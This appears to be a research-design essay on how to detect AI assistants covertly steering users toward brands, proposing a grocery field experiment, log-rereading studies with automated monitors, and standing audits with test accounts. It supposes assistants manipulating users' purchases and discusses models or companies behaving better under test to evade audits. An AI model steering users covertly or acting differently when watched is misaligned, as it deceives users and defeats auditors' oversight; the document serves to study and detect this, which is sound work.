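Measuring drift or outside checking is intrusive because someone has to follow what people buy and read. Replaying real questions is also intrusive because it sends private messages to a second assistant. Karnam and colleagues found personal data in 35% of the donated conversations, and in more than half of those about mental health. Auditors can avoid exposing such data by writing their own questions, but they would then miss an assistant that steers only users with a certain income or history.

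Mitchell and colleagues recommend privacy-preserving methods such as local differential privacy, in which each user's device adds random errors to its data before sending it. For example, Ana's device could report only whether the latest appliance recommendation was for Norvel, and give the wrong answer a quarter of the time. Nobody could be sure from a single report whether the assistant had recommended Norvel. If honest advice favored Norvel 60% of the time and steered advice 70%, then 55% and 60% of the reports would be "yes", so the gap would shrink from ten points to five.

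Each report would then provide about 0.0051 nats of evidence, and an observer who initially suspected steering with 1% probability would need about 900 reports instead of 213 recommendations to reach even odds. An auditor of a popular assistant could collect that many in a day. The reports would reveal only the tilt, so the auditor would still have to read the assistant's answers to find out which options or facts it had left out.

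## Experiments and audits that would test detection

An auditor who reads an assistant's answers may find a tilt towards Norvel, but only an experiment on people can show whether Ana would have noticed it. Velez and colleagues ran the closest experiment, but all their participants already knew the assistant when the steering began, and the instruction to steer never changed. Fan and colleagues tracked people's trust as they read a series of misleading AI explanations, but didn't vary the pace either. No published study appears to vary both people's familiarity with the assistant and the pace of the steering in the same experiment.

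### A month of groceries

A field experiment could cross them using real but harmless choices. Participants would use an assistant for everyday tasks for 16 weeks. On each weekday of the last four weeks, they would also choose between five supermarkets' own-brand versions of a grocery item, such as coffee or soap. The five versions would cost the same and be about equally good. The assistant would recommend one, and the researchers would later send participants the ones they picked.

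For each person, the researchers would draw one supermarket at random as the target. An honest assistant would recommend it about 20% of the time. The steered assistants would recommend it more often, either gradually or abruptly:

| Week of grocery choices | Gradual | Abrupt | Unsteered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 44% | 60% | 20% |
| 3 | 56% | 60% | 20% |
| 4 | 68% | 60% | 20% |
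| Expected recommendations of the target, out of 20 | 10 | 10 | 4 |

Both steered groups get six extra recommendations of the target. These come in week 3 on average in both groups, so neither group has to remember further back than the other.

Half of the participants would keep the same assistant for all 16 weeks. The other half would switch after week 12 to one with a different name, appearance and writing style, and no memory of them. Both groups would spend the same amount of time in the study and differ only in their history with the assistant. The steering would last only four weeks because the new assistant would soon become familiar.

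Assigning familiarity at random matters because earlier studies, such as the one by Poonsiriwong and colleagues, mostly measured trust that people already had, and people with more trust may also differ in other ways. The researchers would still have to check that 12 weeks of use had built trust, which they could do by counting how often people opened a page comparing all five products before accepting a recommendation.

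Software should pick the brand, and the model should only write the explanation, using true facts. Telling the model to steer users is too imprecise. When Velez and colleagues tested their first draft, the assistant raised basic income in 8 of 40 conversations (20%) when told to argue for it and in 2 of 40 (5%) when told to argue against it. After tuning, the figures were 30% and 23% in tests, but the gap was wider in live use.

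### How many people it would take

Suppose that 20% of steered people and 12% of unsteered people say that the assistant steered them, which is a d′ of about 0.33. Those rates are close to what Salvi and colleagues found with e-books. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of finding a real difference (80% power) and accept a 5% risk of a false positive, which puts 0.84 and 1.96 into the formula for the number of people per group:

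n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

n = 7.85 × (0.16 + 0.1056) / 0.08² ≈ 326

That is enough to show that people can detect one kind of steering. The worry about Ana is more specifically that a gradual pace hides steering better when the assistant is familiar than when it is new. Testing this means measuring the difference in detection between abrupt and gradual steering with a familiar assistant, then comparing it with the same difference for a new one. Because four groups contribute random error instead of two, detecting an eight-point effect requires about 652 people per group.

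Each steered group needs an unsteered control group for comparison, but a control group has no steering pace to vary, so groups steered at the two paces can share one. The design therefore needs four steered groups and two control groups, or 3,912 people who finish. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, 81% of participants answered the final survey. At that rate, the researchers would have to start with about 4,830 people, about 50% more than the 3,160 in that experiment. If the true effect were four points, they would need four times as many.

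The analysis should compare d′ between groups, because raw percentages can mislead. Suppose familiar users are as sensitive as new ones but less willing to accuse, with a false-alarm rate of 5% instead of 12%. Their hit rate would then be about 9.5%, and the gap between hits and false alarms would shrink from 8 points to 4.5. A researcher who compared only those gaps could wrongly conclude that trust had made people worse at detecting steering. A probit regression, which works on the same scale as d′, avoids this mistake.

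### Asking without giving the answer away

A question about steering can create the suspicion it is supposed to measure. The final survey should therefore begin with an open question and become more specific, without letting people go back:

1. "How would you describe the assistant's grocery advice to a friend?" Coders who don't know which group a person was in would look for any mention of favouritism or a hidden motive.
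2. "Was the assistant steering you towards anything?" People would answer yes or no and say how confident they were.
3. "If it favoured one supermarket, which one?" Everyone would answer, including those who had just said no.

Asking everyone, which the e-book experiment didn't do, would reveal people who, as Ana might, noticed that one name kept coming up but didn't find it suspicious. Random guesses would be right 20% of the time. The researchers would also assign targets to the unsteered people, without steering them toward those targets, to check how often people named the right one by luck.

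A person who answers such a question in week 2 will read the assistant's advice more carefully in week 3, and the control groups can't correct for this effect. Each participant should therefore answer these questions only once. To learn when people begin to notice, the researchers could recruit extra participants and end the study early for them.

Dropout is a serious problem because the people who notice steering may be the ones who leave. Suppose 200 of 1,000 steered people notice and half of them quit, while nobody else leaves. Only 100 of the remaining 900 people, or 11%, would report steering. That is lower than the 12% who would report it in the control group, so the experiment would seem to show that nobody can detect steering.

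Velez and colleagues had the same response rate in all three groups, and respondents had similar characteristics in each, which is reassuring. Other studies have lost more people. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) describes a four-week study in which 28 of the 105 participants dropped out and the researchers excluded another 10 for failing attention checks.

The best remedy for dropout is to pay people to answer the same three questions when they leave the study. Without those answers, if 81% of steered people respond and 20% of them say they noticed, the true share could be anywhere from 16% (if none of the missing people noticed) to 35% (if all of them did).

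### Giving the same conversations to different readers

The grocery experiment would show whether people notice steering, but not why they miss it. They might forget the earlier answers, trust the assistant too much to look for a pattern, or have no way to know what honest advice would look like. A second experiment could separate these explanations by giving the same conversations to different readers.

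This test would use 200 complete logs from the first experiment, with their owners' permission. Half would come from unsteered assistants, a quarter from gradual steering and a quarter from abrupt steering. After the final survey, but before learning whether their assistant had steered them, the owners would reread their 20 grocery conversations in order. After each one, they would estimate the probability that the assistant was steering and name the most likely target. Ten outsiders and several automated monitors would do the same for each log. All the human readers would know that half of the logs were steered.

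If owners do much better when rereading than they did in the survey, memory is probably part of the reason, though they also now know to look for something. If outsiders do better than owners with the same log, the owners' trust may be making manipulation harder for them to detect. Half of the outsiders would also see what an unsteered assistant had recommended that day. If this helps much more than anything else, people mainly lack a comparison.

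The researchers could also make weaker versions of each log by replacing some of the extra recommendations with honest ones. Each grocery conversation is a single question and answer, so the rest of the log would still make sense. Outsiders and monitors would read versions with two, four and six extra recommendations, which would show how strong the tilt must be before anyone notices it.

Researchers who plant the steering themselves have a correct answer to score people against. Human ratings are a less reliable standard. In the study by Shen and colleagues, two trained raters scored 17 conversations for manipulation from 1 to 5 and gave the same score to only about a third of them. An automated judge's scores correlated at 0.57 with human ratings.

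A monitor that works on one subject may fail on another. In their study of harmful manipulation, Akbulut and colleagues collected 5,401 human annotations to check their automated judge. They used the judge only on policy conversations because they hadn't validated it for finance or health.

A monitor that simply flags any log in which one supermarket comes up at least nine times in 20 would set a demanding standard. If recommendations are independent, it would catch about three-quarters of the steered logs with six extra recommendations and wrongly flag about one honest log in 20, for a d′ of about 2.3. If a language model that reads the whole log does worse, it is probably giving too much weight to tone.

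The researchers could measure how many conversations detection takes with survival analysis, which studies the time until an event and can include people for whom it never happens. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) proposes using it to study how long strangers, colleagues and close friends would take to notice that an AI copy had replaced someone they had been talking to. Its plan includes interviews about what gave the copy away, and similar interviews would be useful here. Readers who judge 20 conversations in a row will eventually suspect some honest assistants, so the researchers would have to compare how quickly readers become suspicious of steered and honest logs.

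### An audit that never stops

A standing audit could show whether any company is steering its users now, which neither experiment would do. It would ask deployed assistants the same questions month after month, much as the auditors in Boston presented financial advisers with the same portfolios. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) showed that this is affordable in *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*. They put more than 12,000 questions to 12 models almost daily from July to November 2024, and spent about $33,000 plus $11,300 in free credits.

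The answers showed both gradual drifts and abrupt shifts. These changes were often mild but persisted across questions. Some coincided with updates the companies had announced, but others had no known explanation, so an audit can show when an assistant changed without showing why.

Cen and colleagues also separated questions whose answers should stay the same from questions whose answers might change with the news. An audit of shopping advice could do this by pasting a fixed list of kettles, prices and test results into some questions and leaving it out of others. If the assistant came to recommend Norvel more often only in the questions without the list, Norvel might have launched a better kettle, but an increase in both kinds of question would mean that the assistant itself had changed.

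The audit would run pairs of test accounts with identical histories and one difference, such as a free plan with advertising versus a paid plan without it, or an eight-month-old account versus a new one. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) describes AI agents that operate such accounts, using personas based on survey data. Any odd habits an agent has should cancel out when it plays the same persona in both accounts.

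Each question needs many repeats because an assistant's answers vary. Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026), in *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, put 117 real shopping questions to ChatGPT and Gemini three times each. Of all the products named in two ChatGPT answers to the same question, on average about 18% appeared in both. For Gemini, the average was about 29%. The true overlap is somewhat higher because the researchers counted different names for the same phone as different products.

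Auditors should also spread repeat runs over different days. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) found that every model's scores differed more from one day to the next than between two runs on the same day. The question order changed daily but stayed the same for runs within a day, which may explain part of the difference. An auditor who estimated normal variation from same-day repeats would still raise too many false alarms.

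If an assistant recommends Norvel 60% of the time on one kind of account and 70% on the other, an auditor would need about 350 independent answers from each to detect the difference with 80% power. Because answers to the same question are not fully independent, a cautious auditor might collect 1,000 a month from each kind of account by asking 200 questions five times each.

An audit also has to start before the assistant changes. According to Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues, OpenAI expanded advertising in ChatGPT to 31 European markets in August 2026. Auditors with a year of earlier answers could have checked its promise that advertisements wouldn't change the chatbot's replies. Old answers can be impossible to recreate. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) found that two releases of Grok differed in which users they answered and what they told them, but nobody can now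 query the older one, Grok 3. Auditors should therefore save every answer and keep a fixed reference for comparison, in the form of a downloadable model whose behaviour no company can change.

### What test accounts can miss

Many audits, including the one by Cen and colleagues, question models through the interfaces that companies sell to software developers, but Ana uses an app. Cen and colleagues left chatbot apps out because of limits on the number of questions and because past chats would have affected later answers. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues sent the same question to the app and the developer interface within a fraction of a second and compared the websites that each answer cited. On average, the two answers had 12% of their websites in common for ChatGPT and 15% for Gemini. An audit of shopping advice should therefore use the apps.

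Personalisation makes this harder, because a test account doesn't have Ana's history. Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025), in *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, had 800 people ask ChatGPT or Gemini set questions from their own accounts. When the question asked for company recommendations, Tesla appeared in 35% of their answers, compared with 93% when the researchers queried the models without any user history. Simulated accounts with a written user profile produced answers at least as varied as those from real accounts, but not necessarily the same answers.

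An assistant can also carry what it has learned about a user into an unrelated subject. In the political audit, Grok was the only system whose answers on gun control matched the views on abortion that a user had expressed earlier in the conversation. An audit with a few bland personas could therefore miss steering aimed at particular users.

Real conversations would fill that gap, but an assistant's responses may shift because the user has changed. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) found that a companion chatbot's responses shifted over four weeks, with fewer probing replies to people who were in distress or seeking help. The analysis followed each user week by week and tested separately whether users had begun to bring up different things. An audit of Ana's logs would need a similar check, because her assistant might recommend more expensive ovens after she got a raise.

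Companies hold most of these logs, but Mitchell and colleagues point to schemes through which users donate their chats. *From Prompt to Purchase* (2026) used a panel whose members had agreed to let researchers link their conversations with AI assistants to their browsing. It reports that assistants can move people towards brands they had previously shown no interest in. Volunteers may be unusually relaxed about privacy, so researchers can't assume they represent everyone.

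European law may soon provide another way to test detection. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission placed ChatGPT under the strictest tier of the Digital Services Act, which applies to services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU (Schumacher, 2026, *EU puts ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under stricter rules*). From January 2027, OpenAI will have to undergo independent audits, publish a register of advertisements and give approved researchers access to data (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026, *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*). But the Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine, so it is unclear how far these duties cover conversations in which the assistant doesn't search the web. The conversation in which Ana got her kettle advice could be one of them.

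### Assistants that behave better under test

A model might also recognise an audit and behave differently. *AI Knows When It's Being Watched* (2026) told models they were being monitored and measured how varied their vocabulary was. Variety rose by about 22% when the observer was an AI system and by about 25% under strict monitoring by a human. The result may not apply to audits of product recommendations, which are very different from word choice. Auditors also wouldn't announce themselves, though a model might still recognise 200 neatly worded questions about kettles as a test.

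A company could also identify the test accounts and give them honest answers, much as Volkswagen's diesel cars ran cleanly only during emissions tests. To check for this, auditors could have volunteers ask the assistant some of the same questions from their own accounts. If the assistant mentions Norvel much more often to the volunteers than in its answers to the test accounts, the company may have identified the test accounts. Personalisation could produce the same gap, so the auditors would have to build new test accounts that match those volunteers and see whether the gap disappears.

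### Consent and the Zurich experiment

Researchers who steer people in secret can harm them. In a University of Zurich experiment on the Reddit forum r/changemyview, for example, AI accounts argued with people who didn't know they were talking to AI. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the researchers didn't ask for anyone's consent and knowingly broke the forum's rule against AI-generated comments. One account posed as a trauma counsellor, and another as a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

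The researchers argued that the subject was important, that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible and that they had checked every comment for harm. The moderators complained to the university, which gave the lead researcher a formal warning but initially refused to block publication, calling the risks minimal and the insights important. Reddit's top lawyer called the experiment "improper and highly unethical", and 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that the university then said the results would not be published.

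The researchers had a point, since nobody can study covert steering after announcing it. But people can agree to have a certain kind of information withheld from them, as the participants in the basic income experiment did. For the grocery study, a consent form could say that the assistant may sometimes try to influence choices for the research, and that the researchers will explain how at the end. This would make people warier than Ana is, so the study would probably overestimate how often ordinary users notice steering.

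The choices should also be ones nobody will regret for long. Akbulut and colleagues used invented funds and food supplements because they considered it indefensible to cause real harm in an experiment. The grocery study would keep the assistant from steering anyone on health, money or personal problems, even though people's resistance matters more there. An ethics board should approve the plan, and someone outside the research team should have the power to stop it.

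Afterwards, the researchers should tell each person which supermarket the assistant had favoured and how, and let them swap any item before the parcel leaves. Akbulut and colleagues explained their deception in a video and a written text, followed by a compulsory quiz to make sure people had understood. The survey has to come before the explanation, because learning the truth changes what people report. In the experiment by Smith and colleagues, people who had used the chatbot without warnings rated its advice as more biased after the explanation than before it, by about one point out of seven.

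The audit raises fewer of these problems because its test accounts interact only with software. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) contrasts research that only observes how a platform responds to fake accounts with a study in which 102 automated accounts befriended more than 8,000 real Facebook users. It argues that researchers running the second kind of study should ideally go through ethics review and tell people the truth afterwards. Volunteers who donate logs still need protection, because they may forget that researchers can read what they type. Mitchell and colleagues recommend dynamic consent, which lets people review and change what they share during a study.

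The researchers should also contact everyone in the grocery study a month later to check whether they still prefer the supermarket that the assistant pushed. If they do, the explanation didn't fully undo the steering, and the researchers should give them a fair comparison of all five supermarkets. Velez and colleagues planned a similar follow-up survey four weeks after their first but dropped it because the effect was so small.
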